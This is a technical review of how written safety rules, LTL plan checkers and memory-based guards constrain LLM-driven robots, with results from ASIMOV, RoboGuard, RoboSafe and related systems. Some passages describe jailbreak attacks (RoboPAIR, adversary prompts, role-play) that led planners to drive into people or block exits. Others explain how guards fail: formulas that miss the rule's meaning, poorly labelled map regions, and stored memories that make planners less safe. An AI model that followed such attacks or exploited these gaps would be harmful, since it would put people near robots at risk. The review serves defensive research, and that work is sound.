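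### Amending and merging can make things worse

Sermanet and colleagues recorded scores after one, two, five and ten rounds of amendment. The table gives the average of normal and adversary mode.

| Rounds | 32 merged rules from images | 128 merged rules from images | Asimov's Three Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 79.2% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
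| 10 | 81.3% | 84.3% | 67.7% |

The researchers emphasise the 32-rule constitution, which improved by 11.9 points after five rounds. Its original version, however, scored 79.1% in normal mode, compared with 83.6% for no constitution, so the rules seem to have made Gemini's everyday judgement worse. Some of them may have been too broad. One requires the robot to avoid unnecessary actions that could waste resources, and a strict reader could use that to reject many harmless instructions. After five rounds, the normal score was 86.7%, and the adversary score had risen from 58.4% to 74.6%.

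The Three Laws lost 7.4 points over ten rounds. Their normal score fell from 85.1% to 81.5%, and their adversary score from 65.1% to 54.0%. The surgery example suggests a reason. A flat ban on injuring people leaves little room for interpretation, even for a model told to call good bad. But once the law permits whatever minimises harm, the model must judge what is harmful, and the adversary prompt has corrupted that judgement.

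This would also fit with how the generated rules improved. They were vague at first, so amendments gave the model more text to compare each case with. Sermanet and colleagues similarly suggest that long, specific constitutions resist the adversary prompt because they rely less on the model's own idea of goodness. Their example is a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can check without any view on ethics. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying how specific the rules are while keeping the length the same.

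The science-fiction experiments show a similar split. After one amendment, the Three Laws' score rose from 91.0% to 95.8% in normal mode but fell from 70.9% to 45.0% in adversary mode. The paper's abstract gives 95.8% as the top result with any constitution, so a human-written constitution with one amendment did as well as any generated one. The score covers only the 189 answers on which all three human raters agreed. Across the generated constitutions, amending raised the average score by at most 3.7 points, after two rounds. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure the effect of each amendment, since some lower the score.

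Merging had mixed results too. A constitution of 128 image-derived rules picked at random averaged 77.9%, while one of 128 merged rules averaged 74.5%. The two were almost equal in normal mode, at 86.4% and 85.6%, but the random rules did six points better in adversary mode. Auto-Merge may have removed some of the specific rules that are hardest to reinterpret, as well as repetition that helped the model follow its instructions. Sermanet and colleagues say that Auto-Merge leads to the most aligned constitutions, which is true of their highest-scoring amended versions but not of this pair.

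The difference could also be luck. The full results contain two merged science-fiction constitutions with the same name and 128 rules each. They differ in length by only 1%, yet one averaged 77.3% and the other 81.7%. They could be two runs of the same method, or one text before and after light editing. Either way, the 4.4-point gap between them is larger than the 3.4-point gap between the random and merged rules. Finding out whether merging helps would require testing several constitutions of each kind.

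The particular hazards behind a constitution apparently made little difference, which also counts against the idea that good rules need realistic hazards. Both unamended 128-rule science-fiction constitutions scored higher than their image-derived counterpart, which averaged 74.5%. After ten rounds of amendment, the science-fiction rules scored 83.6% and the image-derived rules 84.3%. More than four-fifths of the human labels are for everyday images and injuries, which should have favored the image-derived rules.

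None of these experiments measures the effect of one rule on the hazard that prompted it. To measure that, a developer would add the new rule and retest the planner on a group of cases it had gotten wrong. The ASIMOV comparison changes a whole constitution at once and averages over thousands of unrelated instructions, so the benefit of a useful rule about stoves could be too small to see in the average.

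The models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, are also several generations behind those that now control robots. A stronger model would probably do better without rules, which leaves less room for rules to help in normal mode, but it might follow a long constitution more faithfully. Only a rerun on newer models with the same constitutions could show which effect is larger.

Jindal and colleagues later built ASIMOV-2.0 with newer generators, adding video and tests of whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises the main weaknesses the benchmark exposed: models handled text better than video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body, and small models that run on the robot did worse than large ones in the cloud. A written constitution is most likely to add knowledge to the small models, if a larger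 model writes it, but a long one may also be harder for them to follow. Google's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests tool calls instead.

### Rules from failures that happened

Rules can also come from real accidents instead of imagined failures. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a language-model agent writes programs for real robots and turns its accidents into rules for later programs. After one robot turned on the spot and hit a cabinet with the back of its base, the agent checked the area the base would sweep before every move. Another time, the robot overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting. The operator told it to stand up first, and the agent kept the correction as a rule. When a robot arm's elbow hit a camera, the agent restricted the arm to natural postures and kept it away from the cameras.

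These rules are more concrete than most of those in the image-derived constitutions, and each one corrects a mistake the robot made. But they cover collisions and loads, which sensors can detect. The same method would be a bad way to learn about hazards like a soft toy on a stove, because the robot would learn the rule only after a fire.

Simulation avoids that problem. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines existing safety rules using recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe. One set contains 100 recordings of simulated household robots, averaging about five events each, and 52 of the recordings are unsafe. The method uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that match the examples of one kind and exclude the others. The safe recordings therefore count as evidence against any rule that would block them. Auto-amending has no comparable set of labelled cases and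 works only from the latest problem the model has generated.

Rules drawn from real failures still need merging. *AgentGuard* (2026) does this for AI agents that write software, with stricter conditions than Auto-Merge. It combines two rules only if they restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions and require the same safe response. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases without blocking additional legitimate work, and merged rules keep their exceptions. If two rules prescribe different responses to seemingly the same action, the system keeps them separate or narrows the conditions for each.

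Under these conditions, a vague duty to prevent fires could not replace a rule about fabric on burners. Each rule is also linked to the failures that support it, so a developer can look up why it exists before changing it. The published robot constitutions have no such links. The method should suit robots as well, though the coding work does not show how often it would merge their rules correctly.

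Developers can also work from general principles to cases. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) starts with 20 abstract safety principles and converts them into rules about categories of objects. One rule against contaminating food applies to anything tagged "food" and any container or surface. A similar rule about flammable objects and heat sources would cover the soft toy and the tea towel without a separate record for each, if the system tags both as flammable.

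The 20 rules cover about 80% of the 388 hidden risks in IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks. A risk counts as covered if at least one rule could apply to it. The robot must still identify the objects and apply the rule in time, so the share of accidents it prevents could be much lower. No rule applies to the remaining risks, roughly 78, and a developer would need found hazards most for these.

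## How does a written rule become a constraint that a plan checker enforces?

A planner may overlook a rule in its prompt, or a user may persuade it to ignore the rule. A plan checker avoids this problem because it always gives the same verdict for the same plan and formula, whatever the user has told the planner. The weak point is now the translation of the rule into a formula, because the checker will enforce the formula even if it is wrong.

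### Constraints fixed in advance

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early checker of this kind. A designer writes constraints in English, such as not picking up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. GPT-4 translates each one into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formula. The software joins the formulas into one and converts it into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as the robot acts. When the software blocks an action, a language model tells the planner which constraint the action would have broken.

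In the pie example, the translation replaces "fish" with "salmon" and "fridge" with "freezer", presumably because those were the closest names on the list of known objects. The expert has to notice such substitutions and decide whether they matter.

Yang and colleagues tested the safety chip on simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each. In the more realistic of two experiments, the planner followed the constraints in 30% of runs when its prompt left them out and 56% when its prompt included them. The chip raised this to 94%, or 100% once experts had checked the formulas. The experts' checks also raised the share of completed tasks from 88% to 98%, because mistranslated constraints had been blocking some tasks.

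The 100% result shows that the enforcement works, but not that the constraints were the right ones, because the same verified formulas both blocked actions and defined what counted as safe. The simulator also made the task easier by providing the true state of every object.

In tests on a real robot with up to ten constraints per task, the planner that had the constraints in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints and in none with more than five. With the chip, every run was safe. The tests covered only two tasks, and some constraints were arbitrary, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up a book, so common sense couldn't help the planner follow them. Newer models would probably do better, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a planner will apply every rule in a constitution that has hundreds.

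The chip's constraints also name particular objects and places, such as "never put book in mailbox", which would not stop a robot from putting a magazine there. A formula written after the soft-toy case would cover only that toy and that stove. This may be acceptable in a factory where every object is known, but a household robot would need new formulas whenever someone brought home something flammable.

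### Constraints written for the current map

RoboGuard keeps the rules fixed but writes new formulas as the robot's map changes. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The planner, which used GPT-4o, could send the robot to a place, have it inspect an object or answer a question, but had no command for picking anything up.

The map is a graph. Some nodes are regions the robot can drive to, and others are objects, including people. Links show which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each region. Mapping software adds to the graph as the robot explores.

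For the main experiments, the designers wrote three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A separate copy of GPT-4o, called the root-of-trust model, receives these rules, a description of the robot's commands and the current map. It takes the rules one at a time and writes formulas, giving a reason for each formula. For example, if the map places a person in the region "ground_21", the model may write a formula that forbids the robot from going there.

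In one physical trial, an attacker got the planner to look for a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, the root-of-trust model generated a formula that stopped the robot from approaching. The safety chip could have stopped the robot only if a designer had written a constraint about that person beforehand.

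### Running plans through one rule

An LTL formula describes a sequence of steps. In RoboGuard, each step is one command in the plan, and the basic statements are about commands, such as "this step is `goto(exit_1)`". The operators below combine these basic statements.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!a` | a is false at this step |
| `a & b` | a and b are both true at this step |
| `a -> b` | if a is true at this step, b must be true as well |
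| `X(a)` | a is true at the next step |
| `F(a)` | a is true at this step or a later one |
| `G(a)` | a is true at this step and every later one |
| `a U b` | b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that |

Take the rule "do not obstruct exits". The formula `G(!goto(exit_1))` would enforce it by keeping the robot away from the exit altogether, which also stops the robot from using the door. RoboGuard's instructions to the root-of-trust model suggest a milder pattern:

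`G(goto(exit_1) -> F(!goto(exit_1)))`

Whenever the robot goes to the exit, a different command must come later in the plan. The automaton for this formula needs only two states, "clear" and "at exit", and starts in "clear". The command `goto(exit_1)` puts it in "at exit", and any other command puts it in "clear". The checker accepts the plan if the automaton finishes in "clear".

| Plan | States, starting from "clear" | Verdict |
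|---|---|---|
| `inspect(desk_1)`, `goto(exit_1)` | clear, at exit | Reject |
| `goto(exit_1)`, `goto(hallway_1)` | at exit, clear | Accept |
| `inspect(desk_1)`, `goto(ground_7)` | clear, clear | Accept |

The third plan is the dangerous one if "ground_7" is the map's name for the space in front of a fire door. The name doesn't suggest an exit, and RoboGuard instructs the model not to infer much from generic names. The model might recognise the exit if the map shows a door beside the region, but it would still have to guess where the door leads. If it writes no formula for "ground_7", the robot can park there. This kind of labelling occurs in a sample map in the paper, which has two regions with nondescript names and three objects, two of them doors.

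Even with correct labels, the formula is weaker than the English rule. Because every plan ends, the formula only requires that the last command isn't `goto(exit_1)`. The robot could go to the exit and then answer a user's question. If the checker counts the answer as a step, the automaton returns to "clear" while the robot is still in the doorway. A better formula would require a later command that sends the robot to another region.

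The written reasons can also be misleading. In one published example, the model's written reason is that the robot must leave a doorway immediately, but the formula uses `F`, which only requires the robot to leave eventually. `X`, the operator for the next step, would have been closer to the written reason. A reviewer who read only the English would approve a stricter rule than the one the software enforces.

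*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a later system from the same group that could help with poor labels. In CORE, a VLM infers constraints from camera images. If there is a wet-floor sign, the VLM marks the area around it as unsafe, and a controller adjusts the robot's movements to stay out. CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods without this kind of reasoning. It could in principle recognise a fire door from the sign above it, however the region was labelled on the map. But it has to detect a danger before the robot enters the area, and it does not learn rules from its failures.

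### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always provides a plan that satisfies the safety formulas, whatever the planner proposes. So even an attacker who completely controls the planner can't get a plan that violates those formulas through this stage.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the formulas are right. In the "ground_7" example, the plan satisfies every formula, but the robot still blocks the fire door. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formulas match the designer's understanding of what is safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a formally valid plan can miss the intended meaning when assumptions about the environment are wrong.

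The proof also relies on the formulas being co-safe, and this step needs qualification. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it does so within finitely many steps, whatever happens afterward. `F(goto(desk_1))` is co-safe because it stays satisfied once the robot has gone to the desk. `G(!goto(exit_1))` is not co-safe for a robot that keeps running, because the robot could still go to the exit at any later step.

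According to the proof, the formulas are "definitionally finite and thus co-safe". A finite formula can still describe an endless sequence, so this argument holds only if the formulas apply to plans that end. After the last command of such a plan, the checker can confirm that the robot never went to the exit. The paper's appendix uses this finite reading, in which a plan passes if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last command. The guarantee therefore covers one plan at a time, and the checker has to test each new plan.

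The finite reading also affects which automaton the software should build. RoboGuard uses Büchi automata, which are designed for endless sequences. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it keeps returning to an accepting state as it reads the sequence. For two exits, one correct Büchi automaton waits for a step that is not at exit 1, then for a step that is not at exit 2, and then repeats. A plan that goes to exit 2 and then stops at exit 1 meets both conditions in order, so the automaton ends in an accepting state even though the robot is blocking exit 1. A developer who copies RoboGuard's test of the last state should build an automaton for finite plans instead.

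If any part of the plan fails, the published algorithm rejects the plan and returns only the safety formulas, and the robot may do anything that satisfies them. A wheeled robot that must stay out of certain regions can usually satisfy them by standing still. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating household agents in simulation, uses a constraint that if the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off. A cooking robot that stopped halfway through a recipe with the stove on would break this constraint, so a checker that rejects plans also needs a safe way to finish.

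### How RoboGuard performed

The main experiments tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an exit, entering a hazardous area and colliding with a person. Ravichandran and colleagues worded each behaviour in ten ways and tested each wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The automated attack RoboPAIR got the unguarded planner to produce an unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials. With RoboGuard, this fell to 2.3%, or about 5 of the 210, so RoboGuard's recall on unsafe plans was roughly 97.5%.

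The researchers then tested attackers that adapted to RoboGuard. An attacker that learned only whether the guard had rejected a plan succeeded in 2.5% of trials. The best-informed attacker, which could also see the map and the formulas, succeeded in 5.2%. Hiding the formulas therefore seems to help a little, but most of the protection remains even when attackers can see them.

In the physical trials, the attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and in none of 35 attempts with it. This is encouraging, but if RoboGuard failed 2.3% of the time, as it did in simulation, it would still have a 44% chance of getting through 35 trials without a failure. The result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 8%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the 35 attempts were five wordings of each of seven behaviours.

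The failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues report that the model struggled with constraints about order and time and with objects whose danger depends on their use, such as a hammer that could be a tool or a weapon. In the office-building simulations, attacks succeeded in 12.8% of trials when the model wrote formulas directly and in 4.3% when it first reasoned step by step. Making the model's output more random raised the rate to 25.7% without reasoning but left it unchanged with reasoning.

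RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in the physical trials, but with so few tasks, the actual rate of blocking safe tasks could still be as high as 26%. The safe tasks were also easy to tell apart from the attacks. The indoor ones included finding a place to sit, counting chairs and checking whether a door was closed, and none required the robot to approach a person. In the published examples, the formulas forbid the robot to enter any region with a person in it or to inspect a hammer or drill, so RoboGuard would presumably block a request to find a lost hammer.

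### Adding a rule for a found hazard

Ravichandran and colleagues rewrote RoboGuard's rules for two other jobs. A disaster-response robot has to find victims, so they removed the privacy rule and told the robot to avoid hazardous areas and not to obstruct first responders. A construction robot has to enter hazardous areas, so they kept only the rules about privacy and harm.

They attacked the disaster robot with requests to block exits or enter restricted areas, and the construction robot with requests to spy on people or collide with them. Only one unsafe plan got through, apparently out of 40. Both robots also completed all their safe tasks. One of these was to triage the people in the scene, which the original rules might well have prevented.

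The experiment shows that developers can adapt the checker to a new job by editing a few sentences. But none of the rules came from a failure, each robot faced only attacks that its own rules addressed, and the researchers did not run the same attacks before and after adding a rule.

For the soft toy, the new rule could be "keep flammable objects away from hot surfaces". To enforce it, RoboGuard needs the robot to have a command such as `place(toy_1, burner_2)`, because its formulas can refer only to commands. The map must include the toy and the burner, and should show whether the burner is on. The root-of-trust model can then write `G(!place(toy_1, burner_2))`. If someone leaves a tea towel on the counter, the model can write a similar formula for it without anyone changing the rule. One rule can therefore cover a whole hazard class, which the safety chip's constraints could not do. However,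 it covers only objects that the map includes and the model recognises as flammable.

The tag-based rules in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* depend less on the model's judgement, because software matches the tags exactly. Assigning the tags still takes judgement, and a missing tag can prevent a rule from applying. For example, the system tags rags and sponges as "cleaning tool", and a tea towel with only that tag would not trigger the rule about flammable objects.

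Some hazards depend on the order of actions. If the burner is cold when the model writes its formulas, the model may not forbid putting the toy there, and the plan could then turn the burner on. The formula `G(place(toy_1, burner_2) -> G(!turn_on(burner_2)))` prevents this by forbidding the robot to turn on the burner at any step after it places the toy there. Other hazards depend on duration, but LTL counts steps rather than minutes. *ProbGuard* (2025), which predicts violations before they happen, gives the example of a stove left on while the agent is away for longer than a set time. It builds formulas automatically from definitions of such unsafe states, so a hazard finder that recorded them could supply its input directly.

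When a language model translates a rule into a formula, it is hard to be sure that the two mean the same thing. A case study cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* found that GPT-5 usually writes formal models with correct syntax, but did not establish how often their meaning is right. SELP, a system covered in the same survey, has a language model write several versions of a formula and chooses among them by vote. Voting should remove occasional errors, but not a misunderstanding shared by most versions.

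*LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into software monitors, using 812 annotated examples that its developers expanded from 203 rules. The monitors reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, so about three-fifths of them remained. In a separate test in a simulated laboratory, the monitors intervened less than 0.5% of the time and did not reduce task success. LabGuard also worked on rules from sources it had not seen before, which is useful for a developer with a new rulebook but does not show whether it would work on new hazards.

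### Checkers that learn from failures

Some newer checkers derive rules from failures. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) pairs a planner with a second language model that reads records of the planner's past attempts and writes LTL formulas to prevent the same mistakes. Each formula requires or forbids a particular next action in a certain situation. For example, if a robot tries to soak a rag before turning on the tap, the simulator returns an error, which the second model can turn into a constraint.

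On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the number completed from 47 to 72. The second model studied the failed tasks before the planner tried them again, so the gain shows that LogicGuard can repair known failures, but not how well the new rules would work on other tasks. In the video game Minecraft, LogicGuard cut failed actions from 23% to 4.5%. Most of the learned rules concern wasted effort or impossible actions, such as making a second wooden pickaxe, and the design leaves safety rules to human experts.

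LogicGuard removes a learned rule if the planner breaks it too many times, on the assumption that the rule is too strict. This keeps a bad rule about pickaxes from stopping the game. It would be dangerous in a safety checker, because a planner in a kitchen could get the soft toy onto the burner by proposing it repeatedly.

*AutoSpec*, which refines rules against labelled recordings, is closer to what a developer with a collection of found hazards would need. Its expert rules are written in the language of *AgentSpec* (2025), where each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. If the rules missed an unsafe recording, AutoSpec broadens them by dropping a condition or adding a new rule. If they blocked a safe one, it adds a condition or an exception. It tries several edits, keeps the one with the best overall score and repeats.

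On the household-robot recordings, the expert rules caught 17 of 52 unsafe cases (33%) and blocked no safe ones. After five rounds of edits, the rules caught 49 unsafe cases (94%) and blocked 4 of 48 safe ones (about 8%). A language model given ten labelled examples caught 48 unsafe cases but raised 9 false alarms. AutoSpec's main advantages over the language model were therefore fewer false alarms and rules that people can read.

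These results may not come from new cases. The paper describes a separate test set, but the reported counts add up to all 52 unsafe recordings in the collection, and the final score is identical to the one on the recordings used to refine the rules. If the test reused those recordings, 94% shows how well the rules fit known hazards and could overstate how well they would catch new ones.

AutoSpec also works with a fixed library of conditions, such as whether the robot is carrying liquid or whether an object is a heat source. It can combine these conditions but cannot add new ones. If the library has no test for flammability, AutoSpec can't write a rule that distinguishes the soft toy from a saucepan, no matter how many kitchen fires the finder records. A person would have to notice the gap and program the test. *RoboSafe* (2025) also runs executable checks, but it uses a memory of past cases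 to decide what to check.

A rule that fits the recordings can still conflict with an older one. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) proposes tests for rules that a language model writes in response to reports of anomalies. Software first checks that the rule has the right form and refers only to things that exist in the system. It then looks for contradictions with existing rules, and finally verifies that the new rule preserves the required safety properties. Auto-Merge has no equivalent check for contradictions with existing rules. None of these tests would detect that a rule had missed the tea towel or banned every saucepan, so a developer would still need labelled examples of both hazardous and safe cases.

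## How can a guard learn from failures without retraining?

A safety memory lets a guard use a past failure before anyone has written a rule about it. Before each action, the guard looks up stored cases similar to the current one and uses their lessons to judge the action.

Suppose the memory contains the soft-toy case, and the planner later proposes putting a tea towel on the stove. If the guard retrieves the soft-toy case, its model receives the lesson along with the new scene and should recognize that it applies. But the guard might instead retrieve a case in which the robot safely put a saucepan on the same stove. Retrieving that case could mislead the guard into allowing the tea towel, even if every entry in the memory is true.

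### How RoboSafe looks up past cases

*RoboSafe* (December 2025) describes a guard with two memories. The long-term memory holds lessons from earlier tasks, and the short-term memory holds the robot's recent steps in the current task. The guard uses its own VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and needs no access to the planner's internals.

Each long-term entry contains a scene, an instruction, an action and the steps before it. It also has a written explanation of the risk and some short conditions in code, such as a test of whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. When the planner proposes an action, the VLM lists the visible objects with their states and materials. Software then gives every entry a score:

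`score = label weight × (0.6 × action similarity + 0.4 × context similarity)`

The context consists of the scene, the instruction and the recent steps. The guard retrieves the three entries with the highest scores.

The label weight favours whichever label is rarer. In an invented example, the tea-towel action has a similarity of 0.8 to both the toy entry and the saucepan entry. The context similarity is 0.6 for the toy and 0.9 for the saucepan, because the pan was on this very stove. Without the weight, the toy entry scores 0.72 and the saucepan entry 0.84, so the harmless case ranks first. If the memory holds 20 safe entries and 5 unsafe ones, the weight makes each unsafe entry count four times as much as a safe one, and the toy entry ranks well above the saucepan entry.

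This correction could go too far, because the paper makes the weight inversely proportional to how common the label is. In a memory with 99 safe entries for every unsafe one, the unsafe entries would take nearly all the places, even when they had little to do with the scene.

The VLM uses the retrieved entries only as examples when it reasons about the current scene and writes new conditions in Python. For the tea towel, a condition might test whether the object is fabric and the burner is on. RoboSafe blocks the action if any condition detects a risk. AutoSpec can only recombine conditions from a fixed library, whereas RoboSafe can write a flammability test when it needs one, provided the VLM has recognised the material.

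RoboSafe checks the recent history separately. At the start of a task, the VLM reads the instruction and infers which actions must come before, soon after or immediately after others. For example, the robot must take a fork out of the microwave before turning it on, and must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. This resembles LTL plan checking, except that a model infers the requirements for each task. If the robot breaks a requirement, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, and the robot then resumes its original plan. The requirements come from the instruction, not the long-term memory, so stored failures would not improve this check.

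### How much of RoboSafe's success comes from memory?

The researchers tested RoboSafe on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe tasks in a simulated home. They used three planners, all based on GPT-4o, and compared RoboSafe with four other guards. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, Poex adds safety rules to the planner's prompt, and AgentSpec enforces handwritten rules. GuardAgent, designed for software agents, received eight worked examples, the same number as RoboSafe. The table gives averages over the three planners, calculated from the paper's results.

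| Guard | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe's main advantage over ThinkSafe is that it still lets the robot carry out safe tasks. Both stop most unsafe tasks, but ThinkSafe also stops about three-quarters of the safe ones. RoboSafe also worked against role-playing prompts designed to trick the planner, with 5.2% of unsafe tasks carried out. It stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a person, though these were only two tasks.

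RoboSafe did much less well on long tasks where the danger lay in the order of actions. The planners produced a safe plan for only 37% of these tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 10% without a guard. The results on shorter tasks may be slightly inflated, because the researchers apparently tuned the guard on the same tasks they reported. They compared several values for the 0.6 in the retrieval formula, and the scores at 0.6 match the main results for the same planner.

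None of the experiments removes the memory, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the stored lessons and how much from Gemini's existing training. The memory also started with only eight entries, which a language model wrote from simulated examples in the training part of SafeAgentBench. These entries loosely count as automatically found hazards, but they come from the same benchmark as the test.

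RoboSafe adds entries to its memory from the tasks it guards if their code runs without errors. The paper doesn't describe any check that the verdict was right, or compare performance early and late in the memory's growth. If RoboSafe wrongly allowed the tea towel, it could save that decision as a safe precedent and retrieve it the next time. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) documents this kind of error in other agents, where a wrong record distorts the current run and storing that run passes the error on. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of one agent, AgentDriver, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though the memory stayed fixed.

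Correct entries can also do harm. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave household planners memories of only harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful instructions. All seven models became less safe. The share of harmful instructions carried out rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a related test, prompts of the same length without the memories barely changed the rates, so the content of the memories was responsible. The entries mostly showed the planner how to do things, such as light something, and rarely when to stop. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests.

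Zhao and colleagues studied a planner's memory, whose entries encourage action more directly than a guard's would. But a guard that saves everything it sees will also collect mostly safe cases, and RoboSafe's label weight is meant to correct this imbalance.

Lessons stored as code can contain security flaws. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which writes a small program for each new kind of risk and reuses or combines these programs later. A model acting as judge found security flaws in over 20% of the newly written programs, so EVOLVE audits each one before storing it. For programming tasks with DeepSeek, the audit cut the share of flawed programs from 45% to 8%. RoboSafe's requirement that code runs without errors would not catch such flaws. EVOLVE judged 93.3% of 45 simulated household cases correctly.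 On a benchmark of software agents, removing the reuse of old programs lowered the score only from 0.91 to 0.89. Most of the benefit came from working out the risks of each new case.

### Removing the hazard instead of stopping

Blocking an unsafe action is often unhelpful. If someone asks for an apple on a plate and the plate is dusty, the robot should wipe the plate rather than abandon the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (July 2026) describes a planner with three memories designed to help it fix such hazards and finish the task.

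The working memory is a graph that records objects' states, such as "dusty" or "switched on", and whether one object is inside, on top of or next to another. After each action, a VLM compares the new camera images with the nearby part of the graph and updates only that part, so if the robot turns away from a running tap, the graph still records that the tap is on.

The factual memory contains the 20 rules described earlier, which people checked in about an hour. Fourteen cover actions that are dangerous in the current state, such as putting food on a dusty plate. The other six cover states the robot must fix before it finishes, such as an open fridge. At each step the planner outputs its next action and the one planned after that. Software compares the later action with the graph, which leaves time to wipe the plate.

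A rule applies only if the graph matches it exactly. The researchers also tried a similarity search that retrieved the two rules closest to a description of the whole scene. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small planner, the share of tasks completed safely was 48.7% with exact matching, 24.0% with similarity search and 18.4% without any memory. Similarity search also reduced the share of tasks completed overall from 71.3% to 62.0%, because irrelevant lessons interfered with planning. A description of a whole kitchen contains so much detail that the one dangerous object barely affects the search. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly proposes retrieving past cases by how actions and responses relate instead of by how the scene looks.

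Exact matching can also miss hazards. The published fire rule applies when a flammable object is *next to* a heat source, but the instructions for updating the graph forbid recording an object as "next to" whatever is supporting it. A soft toy on the counter beside the stove would trigger the rule. If the toy were on the burner, it would be recorded as "on top of" the stove, and the guard would miss the hazard unless another of the 20 rules covers that case.

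The experience memory holds a lesson for each rule on how and when to remove the hazard. When a rule applies, the planner receives the lesson and one successful example. After the task, software checks the recorded graphs, with no human labeling, to see whether the robot removed the hazard in time. It then saves the relevant steps as a success or a failure. Once three successes or three failures have accumulated, a model rewrites the lesson.

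In one example, the robot had to take a peach out of the fridge and put it on a plate. The early lesson was to close the fridge as soon as possible, so the robot opened it, closed it without taking the peach, wiped the plate and had to open the fridge again. The rewritten lesson was to close the fridge right after taking out the last item needed. The early lesson was safe but too broad, a problem that would not have shown up in an experiment that counted only accidents.

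The researchers tested the system on 150 simulated tasks from IS-Bench. The table compares it with two baselines, the same planners without memory and a prompt instructing the planner to reason about safety at every step.

| Planner and method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no memory | 69.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, safety prompt | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Just-In-Time Memory | 71.3% | 48.7% |
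| GPT-4o, no memory | 77.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o, safety prompt | 71.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, Just-In-Time Memory | 81.3% | 66.2% |

The memory made both planners much safer without making them less useful, which the safety prompt failed to do. It worked best on hazards the robot has to clear up after an action. With it, the small planner handled 89.4% of these, up from 46.2%, but only 46.8% of the hazards it had to prevent beforehand. The small planner also relied on a model four times as large to maintain the graph and on the simulator to supply the list of objects.

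Another experiment shows more directly that the system learns. The researchers let the small planner gain experience on 60 tasks and tested it on 90 others. It completed 16 of the 90 safely with no memory, 18 with only the initial lessons and 38 after the 60 tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from experience that carried over to new tasks.

However, the 20 rules stayed the same throughout, so the system only learned better ways to deal with hazards that its rules already recognised. A hazard that no rule covers never triggers a lesson and leaves no record of failure, so a developer who finds one has to add a rule and perhaps a new tag. The automatic marking also relies on the graph, so if the VLM wrongly records a burner as off, the software may save a failure as a success. The researchers consider errors in the graph the system's most important limitation.

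### Trusting a lesson only after enough evidence

RoboSafe can reuse a lesson after a single case. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) address the risk of relying on so little evidence. Their method adapts a guard for software agents, and they did not test it on robots. The guard decides whether to allow or refuse an action, such as sharing a piece of information, and users occasionally report its mistakes.

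At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into general policies. For example, one policy lets professionals in confidential roles share public information such as event schedules. For a robot, reports about the toy and the tea towel might become the policy "keep fabric away from hot surfaces".

That policy would stop a robot from ironing a shirt. LiSA looks for this kind of overreach by grouping similar past cases and finding groups where people allowed some actions and refused others. It then writes local rules that list what distinguishes the two. In one published example, mentioning that a man attended a lecture is acceptable if the lecture was a public talk, but not if it was a meeting of a fringe group. A robot's local rules could similarly separate ironing a shirt from leaving a shirt on a burner.

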